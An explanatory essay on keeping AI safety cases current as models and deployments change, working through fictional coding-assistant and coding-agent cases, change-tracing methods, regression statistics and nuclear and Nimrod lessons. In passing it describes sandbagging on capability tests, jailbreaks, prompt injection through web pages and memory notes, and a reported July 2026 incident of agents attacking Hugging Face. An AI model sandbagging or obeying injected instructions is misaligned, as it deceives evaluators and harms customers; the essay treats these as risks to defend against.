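# Revising an AI Safety Case When the Model or Its Deployment Changes

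## What a safety case is and how it goes out of date

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and railways have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, interest has grown in writing them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models currently available. Usually the developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in it, and a board or regulator then decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the starting point as a presumption that the system is unsafe, which the developer has to overturn.

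A safety case covers one system in one set of circumstances, and with AI models both usually change before long. The developer trains the model further, connects it to new tools or gives more people access to it. Attackers find new methods. At some point the argument that justified the release no longer applies to the system in use, and the developer has to decide how much of the argument to redo.

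### A small example

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a coding assistant, and its staff worry that an amateur could use it to break into the computers that run an electricity network. The safety case below is fictional, and so are its numbers. Its structure is a much shortened version of the cyber risk template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024).

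- Top claim: the assistant does not raise an amateur to the level of a junior security professional at attacking the network.
- Sub-claim: the assistant cannot find the software flaws that an attack needs. Evidence: it solves 10% of a set of flaw-finding puzzles, and junior professionals with a search engine solve 40%.
- Sub-claim: it cannot turn a flaw into a working attack. Evidence: it solves 5% of a second set of puzzles, and the professionals solve 35%.
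- Sub-claim: the puzzles are a fair proxy for real attacks. Evidence: the judgement of outside security experts.
- Sub-claim: the testers drew out the best the model can do. Evidence: a log of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried.
- Assumptions: customers reach the model only through the company's servers, it has no web browser and cannot run programs, and it handles about 100,000 sessions a day.

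The top claim is the statement of safety that the rest of the argument has to establish. A score of 10% supports the top claim only if the claims about fair puzzles and thorough testing both hold. A defeater is a fact or doubt that breaks a step of the argument unless it is answered. One that applies here, from Goemans and colleagues, is that testers under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly.

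The assumptions describe the deployment conditions, meaning everything about the model's use that the argument relies on: users, tools, permissions, safeguards, scale and threats. A careful author turns them into a validity boundary, the stated limits outside which the case no longer holds. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a hypothetical developer sets a boundary that allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps), and for further training using up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. Once the model exceeds these limits, the developer must write a new case.

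Two notations are common. Claims-arguments-evidence, which the list above is based on, links each claim to its evidence through an argument for why the evidence is enough. Goal structuring notation represents the same reasoning as a diagram of goals, strategies and "solutions" (its term for evidence), with separate boxes for context, assumptions and justifications.

### What a safety case is not

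Several other documents are related to a safety case. An evaluation plan sets out which tests a developer will run and how, but does not show whether the model is safe. A risk assessment identifies hazards (potential sources of harm) and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of frontier AI practice, treats that assessment as the groundwork for the safety argument. A system card is a developer's published account of a particular model, with test results and a description of its protections.

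A safety framework applies to a whole company and sets in advance which capabilities require which protections, whatever the model. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer who has followed its framework must still give the reader a reason to believe that doing so keeps the risk acceptable, including a defence of where the thresholds are set.

Developers publish system cards and frameworks. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, sixteen companies had promised a framework and four had released one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller firm Magic. But developers mostly don't write down the argument connecting test results to a conclusion about safety. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues still describe the case for safety in system cards as implicit. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports, which are periodic published assessments of the overall risk from its models, and companies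 that have signed the EU code of practice give the EU AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and mitigations.

### Inability and safeguards

The coding-assistant case is an inability argument, that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Goemans and colleagues require this claim to hold even with every safeguard removed. A safeguards argument is that the model is capable of causing the harm, but protections around it, such as filters and account monitoring, prevent it from doing so. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this a "control" argument. They list two more types for increasingly powerful systems. A trustworthiness argument is that the model behaves well although it could do serious damage, and a deference argument is that credible AI advisers judge the system safe.

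Inability arguments fail when the model gets better, or when its users get better at drawing out what it can do. Loosening a filter doesn't affect them, because they don't rely on it. A single clever prompt can defeat a safeguards argument, even if the model hasn't changed. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a companion piece from what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a safeguards argument usually still includes some claim of inability, such as that the model could not cause harm on purpose. AISI also warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the danger threshold, because small doubts about the tests begin to matter.

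In August 2024 AISI wrote that capability tests were enough to rule out certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing models were too weak. This inability argument no longer holds for frontier models, at least for cyber risk. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could discover software vulnerabilities autonomously. This is the first ability the fictional company had to argue its model lacked.

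### Seven kinds of change

The first kind of change is new weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which make it a different model. Suppose the company fine-tunes its assistant on old security bugs to make it better at reviewing code, and its flaw-finding score rises from 10% to 25%. That is still below the professionals' 40%, but the margin has halved from 30 percentage points to 15, and every score in the safety case was measured on the old weights.

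New tools or permissions can also make a safety case out of date, even without further training. For example, a company might give its assistant a web browser and let it run programs. Goemans and colleagues note that tools and scaffolding can dramatically improve a model's performance on a task, so testers who worked without them measured a weaker system than the one now on sale.

Using more computing power at run time has a similar effect. Many current models can reason for longer or shorter periods before they answer. Epoch AI lists test entries for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched off and with budgets of 32,000, 64,000 and 120,000 tokens (fragments of words). If a developer tested a model only at the lowest budget but sold it at the highest, its safety case would lack test results for the setting it sold.

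New users or greater scale can raise the risk even if the model's abilities don't change. Suppose one session in ten million ends in a serious break-in. At 100,000 sessions a day, the company should expect a break-in about every hundred days. If it opens free accounts and traffic reaches ten million sessions a day, it should expect about one break-in a day.

Weakening a safeguard affects a safety case only if the argument relies on that safeguard. For example, the company might build a stronger assistant and rely on a filter to block requests for attack code. If security professionals complain that the filter blocks their legitimate work, the company might loosen it. This is an ordinary product decision, and the staff who make it may never have read the safety case.

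Better attackers can defeat an unchanged filter, for example by finding a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's protections. The number of published software flaws also changes. Epoch AI counted around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Disclosure lets defenders repair these flaws, but until they do, an old model that can only exploit published flaws has more of them to use.

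New knowledge about an unchanged model is the most awkward kind. Suppose a university group finds a way of prompting the original assistant that raises its flaw-finding score to 45%, or it turns out that the assistant was sandbagging, that is, deliberately doing badly on the test. Either discovery would leave the top claim unsupported and show that it was never as well supported as it seemed. It would also cast doubt on other safety cases that relied on the same testing method, and on any comparative claim (a claim that a new version is no riskier than an earlier accepted one) that used this model as the earlier version.

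A company knows when it retrains a model or adds a browser, but nobody notifies it when a new jailbreak appears. Goemans and colleagues deal with this by building revision into the argument. No one can test for attacks that haven't been invented yet, so their claim about novel cyberattacks depends on the company watching for new kinds of attack, having a written protocol for revising the case, and being able to take the model offline quickly. If the company lets the monitoring lapse, that part of the argument fails, regardless of the model's capabilities.

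They also warn that harm may spread faster than anyone notices it, especially from a model with public weights, which nobody can recall, and that a company has strong incentives against withdrawing a product. Feakins and colleagues object to the structure, because this claim moves directly to evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The objection seems fair, since a protocol is evidence of what a company intends to do but does not show that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk.

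### Updates and reframings

After the fine-tuning on old bugs, the fictional company can rerun both sets of puzzles, enter the new scores and judge whether the remaining margin is enough. This is an update, a revision that replaces evidence or reasoning but keeps the same hazards, system boundary and standard of acceptable risk.

If the company turns the assistant into an agent that works alone for hours, it needs a reframing, which is a revision that changes the hazards considered, the system boundary or the standard of acceptable risk. The template by Goemans and colleagues covers a model that helps a human attacker become more skilled. They leave AI systems that act autonomously, and attacks that grow in number without growing in skill, for later research. A new puzzle score can't fill those gaps, because the original argument doesn't cover these risks.

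The standard for acceptable risk can change even if the model and its deployment stay the same. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a probability of 10⁻⁷ per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. If a regulator cut that figure tenfold, the test results would still be valid but might no longer support the conclusion. The danger in practice is that a developer treats a reframing as an update and puts new numbers into an argument about the wrong hazard.

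### Keeping the document alive

Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers treat a frontier AI safety case as a "living document" throughout the system's life, an idea they credit to Kelly (2017) and Koopman (2022). They suggest that, during development, the developer sketch the argument it hopes to make and use the sketch to choose safeguards, such as filtering the training data, while there is still time to build them in. It should also look for gaps and keep records that may later serve as evidence. The case is then finished and reviewed before the decision on whether to deploy.

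After release, the developer should measure whether the safety case's claims still hold. If the case depends on the model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should track that rate. The developer should also decide in advance which conditions call for a revision. Buhl and colleagues allow for revisions at regular intervals, in response to triggers, or both. A trigger is a predefined event or measurement that requires the developer to reassess the case. Their examples are a new jailbreak and a significant enhancement after deployment.

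Feakins and colleagues think the field has adopted too little of this. In their view, most frontier AI work argues that a model is safe to release because final tests found nothing bad, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its design. They acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss the life cycle, but only briefly. The criticism matters for revision because a developer whose whole argument is a set of final test results can do little after a change except rerun the tests. If the developer has also recorded why it filtered certain data or chose a certain safeguard, it can check which of those reasons the change affects. Buhl and colleagues list when and how to revise a safety case after deployment as a question for further research.

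That question is pressing because new models come out so often. Epoch AI maintains a capabilities index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led it for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus took over in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index through June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, so some of the changes fall within the margin of error. The count also covers all companies, and one company's new model does not by itself invalidate another's safety case.

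A single developer's releases are the better guide to its workload. According to the dates in Epoch AI's table, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and its next three Opus models after gaps of 73, 70 and 42 days. Claude Fable 5 followed 12 days later, on 9 June 2026. On that date, a safety case for Opus 4.5 that allowed for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding would have had more than five months left to run, but Anthropic had already released at least five newer models, counting Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February.

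## Tracing one change through a safety case

A developer that releases a model every couple of months can't rewrite its whole safety case each time, so it needs a way to find the parts a change has broken. Kelly and McDermid (2001), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, worked out such a method for older industries, partly from discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. The engineers said that harmless-looking changes sometimes had large effects, that knock-on effects were hard to see in long text documents, and that the assumptions behind many safety cases were never recorded. British rules required companies to keep their safety cases up to date but gave little advice on how.

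The method has five steps. Steps 1 to 3 find the damage and steps 4 and 5 repair it.

1. Recognise that something has happened which could undermine the safety case.
2. Mark the claims, evidence or context that it touches directly.
3. Follow the links from those elements to everything that depends on them, as far as the top claim.
4. Decide on a repair.
5. Restore the argument, starting from the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

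A repair is itself a change and can damage other parts of the argument, so the engineer takes it back to step 2. It may take several rounds to make the safety case consistent again.

### An invented coding agent

Everything in this example is invented. A company sells a coding agent, a model that writes, runs and fixes software on its own for up to an hour. Reviewers accepted this safety case for it:

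- Top claim: the risk of serious harm is acceptable when the agent works on a customer's code inside a sealed container, an isolated workspace on the company's servers.
- Context: the container has no network connection.
- Context: the company wipes the container after each session, so the agent remembers nothing.
- Claim A (secrecy): the agent cannot send a customer's code or passwords to outsiders. Evidence: an inspection of the container's network settings.
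- Claim B (hostile instructions): outsiders cannot slip instructions to the agent. Evidence: it can read only the customer's files and a scanned offline library of software packages.
- Claim C (destructive actions): the agent deletes or overwrites work without permission in no more than about one session in 1,000. Evidence: 3,000 trial tasks without a failure.
- Claim D (hacking skill): the agent cannot break into well-defended systems. Evidence: the same scores on flaw-finding puzzles as in the coding assistant's safety case, 10% against 40% for junior professionals with a search engine.
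- Claim E (human review): none of the agent's code reaches a live product until an engineer approves it. Evidence: a test of the access permissions.

Customers complain that the agent can't look up current documentation and forgets their projects overnight. The company decides to give it live internet access and persistent memory without changing the model's weights. The memory consists of notes that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones.

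### Finding the damage

Step 1 is easy here, provided the product team tells the people who maintain the safety case. It is harder when a change happens without anyone deciding to make it. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument assumes that drivers act on the buzzer. If it sounds too often, they learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption fails even though nobody has altered the train. Claim E could fail in the same way if engineers who have seen months of good code from the agent start approving its code without reading it.

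In step 2 the engineer puts a cross on the two context statements, about the network and the memory. The engineer doesn't mark the test results yet, because nobody has found a fault in them. If the company had retrained the model instead, the engineer would put a cross on every test result measured on the old weights.

Step 3 follows fixed rules. A challenge to a piece of evidence spreads up to the claims that rest on it. A challenge to a claim spreads up to its parent, down to the sub-claims and evidence beneath it, and sideways to its context. Changing a context statement challenges every claim that cites it and everything beneath those claims. Both context statements in the example are attached to the top claim, so the challenge reaches all five claims and their evidence.

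Kelly and McDermid intend this pessimism. Their rules find every element that the change might affect, and an engineer then judges which ones it does affect. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of the literature, finds that existing methods are generally pessimistic in this way. It also reports that companies still do the work by hand, which is expensive and leads to errors. For the coding agent, the engineer's judgement might look like this:

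| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A (secrecy) | Fails | The agent now has a route to the outside |
| B (hostile instructions) | Fails | Anyone can write a web page that the agent may read |
| C (destructive actions) | Needs new tests | No trial included web access or memory |
| D (hacking skill) | Needs new tests | The agent can now look up published attacks |
| E (human review) | Survives | The permissions don't depend on the network or the memory |

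Claim A fails completely because it was deduced from the absence of a network connection. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use almost the same argument as an example of deductive reasoning: a system with no external network access cannot leak sensitive data. They note that such reasoning is rigorous but needs stable premises. Once a premise is false, the deduction no longer supports the claim at all, unlike a test score, which can get a little worse and still support one. The inspection report is still accurate, but it describes a container that the company no longer uses.

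Web access breaks claim B by exposing the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Memory makes this worse because an instruction that the agent reads on Monday could end up in its notes and affect its work on Friday, after the attacker has taken the page down.

The change may also weaken claim D, even though the weights are the same. The agent solved 10% of the puzzles without a search engine, while the professionals solved 40% with one. Now that the agent has a search engine, it may solve more than 10%.

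Claim E still holds as worded, but it covers less of the risk than it did, because reviewers see the finished code but not the web requests the agent made while writing it. Kelly and McDermid advise engineers to write down why they judged an element unaffected, since a wrong "no impact" decision can hide the full consequences of a change. The note for claim E should record that someone checked whether the agent could use its web access to log in to the approval system.

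A more serious gap in the method is that an engineer can trace only the links already in the argument. The agent could use internet access to overload a stranger's website, or reveal one customer's code to another through its memory. The old safety case had no claims about either hazard, so the engineer has nothing to mark with a cross. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that their diagrams leave out some dependencies, such as one safety analysis using the results of another, but a hazard that nobody has considered is a larger omission.

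The company therefore has to look for new hazards as well as trace the old claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety argument templates for autonomous systems for Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl. They call for an assessment of both the requirements that a change affects and the hazards it might cause. The revision in the example is a reframing because there are new hazards and a wider system boundary, even though the company has not changed the model.

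### Choosing a repair and checking its side effects

Kelly and McDermid illustrate safety case repair with the example of a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond in under 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response measured in testing was 2.4 seconds. Later, someone found a flaw in the analysis tool.

The engineers could accept a weaker argument that rested mainly on the tests, put off the repair and combine it with others, replace the analysis with a different argument, or rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid favour the rerun. If it gave 2.9 seconds, the engineers would have to restate the claim about the analysis, but the 5-second claim would stand.

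This safety case could absorb the damage because it had two independent kinds of evidence and a wide margin, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone. Claim A in the coding agent's safety case had neither. It rested on a single fact about the container, which is no longer true after the company's change.

When a claim has lost its support, Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the requirement can be weakened, the context restricted, or new evidence found. The company could weaken claim A from "cannot send secrets" to "sends secrets in fewer than one session in 10,000". But this would change the standard of acceptable risk, so the people who accepted the original risk should make the decision, not the engineer who edits the document.

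Restricting the context looks more promising. The company could route all the agent's traffic through a gateway that allows only 200 approved documentation and software sites and blocks any request containing a password. It could also keep separate notes for each project and delete them after 30 days. To gather new evidence, testers could plant hostile instructions in copies of the approved sites and count how often the agent obeys them.

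Each of these repairs has side effects. The gateway's logs will contain fragments of customers' code, which the company now has to protect. The list of approved sites becomes part of the context, so the company must reassess the argument when someone adds a site or an attacker takes one over. Blocked requests may lead the agent to try unusual workarounds, which could affect claim C. Testers should therefore run the new trials with the gateway switched on, or they will have to repeat them after it is added.

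Once the repair is settled, the engineer rewords the top claim to describe a container with restricted web access and memory. The engineer then turns to the claims beneath it, and then to the evidence for each.

### When old evidence still counts

Claim C rests on 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. With 3,000 trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At 100,000 sessions a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 destructive sessions a day.

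The bound applies only to the model the company tested and the mix of tasks in the trials. Suppose a third of sessions now use the web, and the agent does something destructive in 1% of those and never in the others. The overall failure rate is then about 0.33%, more than three times the bound. The old trials could not have revealed this, because none of them involved the web.

Memory also undermines the calculation because the rule of three requires independent trials. Each old trial started from an empty container, but now a single bad note can affect every later session on the same project. If testers run 3,000 sessions as 60 projects of 50 sessions each, and one bad note could spoil a whole project, they have only 60 independent trials. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5% of projects.

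Old evidence can carry over if the weights and run-time settings are the same, the claim doesn't depend on the changed context, the tested tasks still resemble real use, and nobody has discredited the test method. The permissions test behind claim E meets these conditions, but the 3,000 trials behind claim C don't. The company can still use those trials to describe how the agent behaves offline.

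Some evidence carries over in part. For claim D, the company can keep the puzzles and the professionals' 40% score, since the professionals haven't changed, and retest only the agent. But the agent can now search the web, so testers must first check that nobody has published the solutions.

Lee and colleagues warn that arguments from similarity get weaker as two systems differ more in design or context. Yet in one of their examples, developers infer that a new diagnostic tool is safe because it shares its core safety features with a tool already used in hospitals and "only the interface has changed". A product team could describe the coding agent's internet access in a similar way, and would miss that two of the five claims had failed.

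### The continuous-evolution pattern

Tracing a change by hand works for one large change. For a stream of smaller ones, Lee and colleagues propose a reusable argument structure that they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U", and it has four kinds of support:

- The developer followed a formal procedure for making the change and can reverse it.
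- The new version shows no statistically significant degradation on safety benchmarks, compared with the previous version or another named system.
- Safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, stay within limits that the developer set in advance.
- An audit trail shows that someone rechecked and approved the updated safety case.

The second item is a comparative claim. Its evidence comes from regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version to see whether anything has got worse. Lee and colleagues also require the evidence to have timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions, so readers can tell which model produced which score.

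For the coding agent, one indicator might be the share of sessions in which the gateway blocks an outgoing password, with a limit of one in 10,000. If the share rises above the limit, the company reopens claim A. The company can also use indicators to recalculate risk during deployment, as in a published safety case for misuse safeguards. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked safety claims to monitoring in operation and to action by those in charge.

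The weak point of the pattern is the phrase "no statistically significant degradation". A small test will seldom detect any degradation, so a developer can meet this criterion more easily by testing less. Suppose the old version fails 3 of 300 trials and the new one fails 8 of 300. If both were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine. A standard test at the 5% level would therefore report no significant degradation, even though failures have more than doubled.

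A non-inferiority test requires the developer to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the new version is worse by no more than a margin fixed beforehand. With a margin of one percentage point, the new version in this example fails because the observed gap is 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues use non-inferiority in a separate pattern, for systems that have no agreed right answers to test against, but it would be the better choice for updates too.

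Their worked example of that pattern shows how easily the comparison can go wrong. An AI model replaced one of two human reviewers who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8%. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid. Lee and colleagues then compare the 2.8% with a limit of 5%, but their formula applies the limit to the difference between the two rates. A 5-point limit on the difference would have allowed human-AI pairs an inconsistency rate of up to 8%.

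The pattern also requires a lot of work. Lee and colleagues write that such living safety cases may not scale to frontier AI because there is too much operational data, arguments are hard to update automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and common standards and tools are lacking.

### How small steps add up

Comparative claims have another problem, which appears only over a series of releases. Suppose the company allows each release to be at most 10% riskier than the one before. The permitted risk would be about 2.1 times the original level after eight releases (1.1⁸) and 3.1 times after twelve. Anthropic released Opus models about every two months on average between November 2025 and May 2026, and at that pace eight releases would take around 16 months. Each release could pass its review while the total risk doubled, without any reviewer having agreed to that increase.

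Ordinary regression tests are unlikely to catch steps of this size. If the failure rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, testers need roughly 130,000 trials of each version for a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level. The 10% rise is the most the rule allows, and many releases will be safer than the last. But a new version can be worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Medical statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials that aim to show a new drug isn't much worse than an existing one. The new drug may then become the standard for the next trial. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. It defines an update as acceptable if no measure of accuracy falls by more than a fixed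 margin and at least one improves.

Requiring each update to improve one measure doesn't prevent the decline. Suppose the margin is one percentage point. One update raises the share of sick patients that the software detects by 0.1 points and lowers the share of healthy patients that it clears by a full point. The next update does the reverse. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 0.9 points. After eight updates in this pattern, both measures have fallen by 3.6 points.

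The usual remedy is to compare every release with a fixed baseline, such as the last version that reviewers accepted on the basis of a full safety case. If each release may be at most 10% riskier than the baseline, that limit still applies to the eighth release. The developer changes the baseline only when it makes a new full safety case. The continuous-evolution pattern allows this because the comparison system doesn't have to be the previous version. But Lee and colleagues found that many published comparative claims don't say whether anyone had shown that the comparison system was safe.

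A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. If the fifth release is twice as safe as the baseline, the sixth can lose all of that improvement and still pass. Feng and colleagues note that comparing with the current version better encourages improvement. A sensible rule would therefore use both comparisons, with the fixed baseline as the minimum standard. The company must also keep the old model running and retest it whenever testers find better methods, or it will compare a new score with an outdated one.

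Testing many updates also raises the chance of approving a bad one. If a test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time, and the company submits eight bad updates, the chance that at least one passes is about 34%. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, accuracy regularly declined under simple approval rules that didn't control for this. Two more elaborate rules limited the decline without blocking many good updates. They compare candidates with the versions already approved and treat the tolerance for error as an allowance that each test uses part of. However, Feng and colleagues assumed that the patients and the source of data stay the same over time, and an AI developer can't assume similar stability when attackers keep improving.

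No choice of baseline would have helped when the coding agent first got internet access. The old agent could not leak a password over the web, so "no more than 10% riskier" has no useful meaning for that hazard. The company needs a direct argument that the new risk is acceptable. Once reviewers accept that argument, the agent with web access can become the baseline for later releases.

### The risk of not updating

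Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers should weigh the risk of updating a system against the risk of not updating it, because the old version may have a critical flaw or its surroundings may have changed. They want developers to investigate both risks properly before deciding.

Suppose an attacker finds a way past the coding agent's gateway, and two customers a day lose passwords. A patch is ready, but full retesting would take 20 days, during which about 40 customers would be harmed. The engineers think there is a 5% chance that the patch contains a new fault, which would harm 10 customers a day until the tests found it. Releasing the patch immediately would therefore harm an expected 0.05 × 10 × 20, or 10, customers. On these numbers the company should release the patch and test it while it is in use. If the patch might instead expose every customer at once, waiting could be better.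 Switching off web access until the tests are finished might be better still.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend releasing a change to a limited group first when its full effect is hard to predict, as it often is with machine learning. Several versions may then be in service together, so the developer also has to show that they interact safely. For the coding agent, the company would need to check what happens when the old version reads notes written by the new one.

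A company could misuse this argument to rush any release. The argument applies only when the current version is causing harm or is likely to. It supports releasing the gateway patch early, but not the original decision to add internet access, because customers who couldn't look up documentation were inconvenienced, not in danger.

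## Revision rules in nuclear power, military aviation and medical devices

Tracing finds the parts of a safety case that a change has damaged. A developer also needs to know who must approve the repair, and when to re-examine the whole argument even though no single change requires it. British nuclear operators have rules for both. They grade every modification by the harm it could do, and they review the entire safety case about every ten years. American makers of medical software can get approval for a set of changes before they make them. The history of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, shows how a safety case can fail when the people who write it trust the system's good record.

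### Nuclear power: grading each change and reviewing the whole

A British nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions, and condition 22 deals with modifications. The regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). According to ONR's *LC22*, its guide for inspectors of April 2026, a modification can be a repair, a replacement part, a new procedure, a software change, an operator's workaround or an edit to the safety case itself. The operator must grade each one by its significance for safety. The guide describes a typical scheme with four categories:

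| Category | What a badly planned or badly executed change could do | ONR's usual part |
|---|---|---|
| 1/A | Substantially raise the radiation risk, for example with a dose above 5 millisieverts outside the site, or alter the main safety arguments | Approves it beforehand |
| 2/B | Cause significant but less serious harm, mostly on the site, without altering the main arguments | Receives notice |
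| 3/C | Cause minor harm inside a building | Normally none |
| 4/D | Nothing that affects nuclear safety | Normally none |

The grade depends on the unmitigated consequence, the harm the change could cause if it went wrong and no safety system worked. An engineer who counted on the existing protections would put most changes in a low category, even though a change might damage those protections. ONR allows limited credit for a proven safety system, but only if the change clearly does not affect it.

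Operators divide larger modifications into stages. ONR can forbid them to start the next stage without its consent, and it can order them to stop. (OpenAI adopted stage-by-stage safety reviews after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.) ONR inspectors check that operators haven't split a category 1 change into smaller ones to avoid scrutiny. They also expect a register of all current and planned modifications, so that two teams don't make conflicting changes to connected equipment at the same time.

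This process starts when somebody proposes a change, but metal also corrodes, experienced staff retire and towns grow up beside plants without any proposal. Condition 15 therefore requires a periodic review of the safety case, whether or not anyone has modified anything. ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022) gives the reasons for an interval of roughly ten years. Over that time, standards and scientific knowledge are likely to change, ageing shows up, and the combined effect of many modifications may reduce safety or make the safety case hard to use. Reviewers also look at changes in management, staffing and the plant's surroundings. They walk round the plant to check that it matches the documents, and they consider at least the next ten years of operation.

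The ten-year interval isn't an explicit legal requirement, and ONR can demand a review sooner. It also expects interim reviews every one to three years, covering the number and importance of modifications since the previous review. ONR's December 2025 guide, *LC 15*, adds a third type of review for exceptional circumstances, such as after an incident.

The full review compares an old plant with current standards for a new one. If the plant falls short, the operator must make all reasonably practicable improvements. British regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A risk that was acceptable ten years ago can become unacceptable without increasing, because a cheaper or better protection now exists.

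Nuclear Engineering International reports that a revised safety case set new operating limits for British reactors in response to cracks in their graphite cores. Engineers expect such cracks as reactors near the end of their design life. The regulator's acceptance of the case depended on a revised programme of inspection and monitoring.

Grading by unmitigated consequence carries over well to AI. The company with the coding agent might have called web access a minor change because a gateway would block passwords. Without the gateway, the agent could send a customer's passwords to anyone, so the change belongs in the top category. The rule against splitting changes would also help when a developer adds a browser one month, memory the next and payment tools the month after. ALARP would apply to old models still on sale, because the best filter available in January may be much worse than the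 best one in June.

Grading works less well for new weights. The amount of radioactive material on a site limits how much can escape, and engineers know a good deal about how it spreads. Nobody can state a similar limit for a newly trained model before testing it. Almost every retraining would therefore have to go into category 1, and the grades would no longer help the developer decide where to focus its effort. The developer could instead assign a grade after a first round of capability tests, but the grade would then depend on the tests that the safety case is supposed to justify.

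The ten-year interval is far too long for AI, because a developer releasing a new model every two months would release 60 between reviews. Even a yearly interim review would come only once every six models. Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are closer to the pace of AI. Separating change control from reviews of drift is still useful. Although a model's weights don't crack as graphite does, attackers learn more about the model, users find new purposes for it, and the staff who understood its safeguards leave. This drift is also harder to predict, since engineers can inspect graphite and estimate how the cracks will grow, while an AI developer has no comparable way to estimate when someone will find the next jailbreak.

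### The Nimrod: thirty years of safe flying

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod had a safety case, completed about 18 months before the accident. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the Haddon-Cave review's finding that the safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". In the completed safety case, 40% of the hazards were marked "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified".

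They also missed that escaping fuel could touch a hot pipe, the danger that destroyed XV230. The pipe was part of the ducts that carried hot air from the engines. *The Nimrod Review* traced the danger to design flaws from three decades, which the consultancy Risktec dates to 1969, 1979 and 1989 in *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. The early flaws concerned the ducts, and the last came with the equipment for refuelling in the air. An engineer who looked only at the refuelling equipment could have found it sound, because the danger depended on where its fuel might go and what was already there. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from both the ducts and the refuelling modification, and so prevented the accident.

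Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says that the people who wrote the safety case therefore set out to record that the aircraft was safe, and didn't look for ways in which it might not be.

A record of safe flying is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a fleet has flown for 1,000 aircraft-years without a fire of this kind (the figures are invented). By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% per aircraft per year. At that rate, a fleet of 20 aircraft would lose one about every 17 years. If only 5% of the flying involved refuelling in the air, only 50 aircraft-years are relevant to the refuelling equipment, and the upper bound rises to 6%. The years before engineers fitted the equipment provide no evidence about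 it.

The Nimrod's record also contained warnings. In chapter 13 of the review, Haddon-Cave criticises managers for failing to monitor the trend in leaks or analyse past duct failures. Over the same period, their resources shrank while demands on the fleet grew. Anyone reviewing the safety case could have used that history to look for faults, but the people who wrote the case treated the absence of a disaster as the main finding.

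An AI model's service record is much shorter than 30 years but can cover millions of sessions. A model that handles 100,000 sessions a day reaches about six million in two months. If none ended in disaster, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one disaster in two million sessions, which would still allow five disasters a day if usage grew to ten million daily sessions. The bound also covers only harms that the company would notice, caused by the kinds of user the model has had so far.

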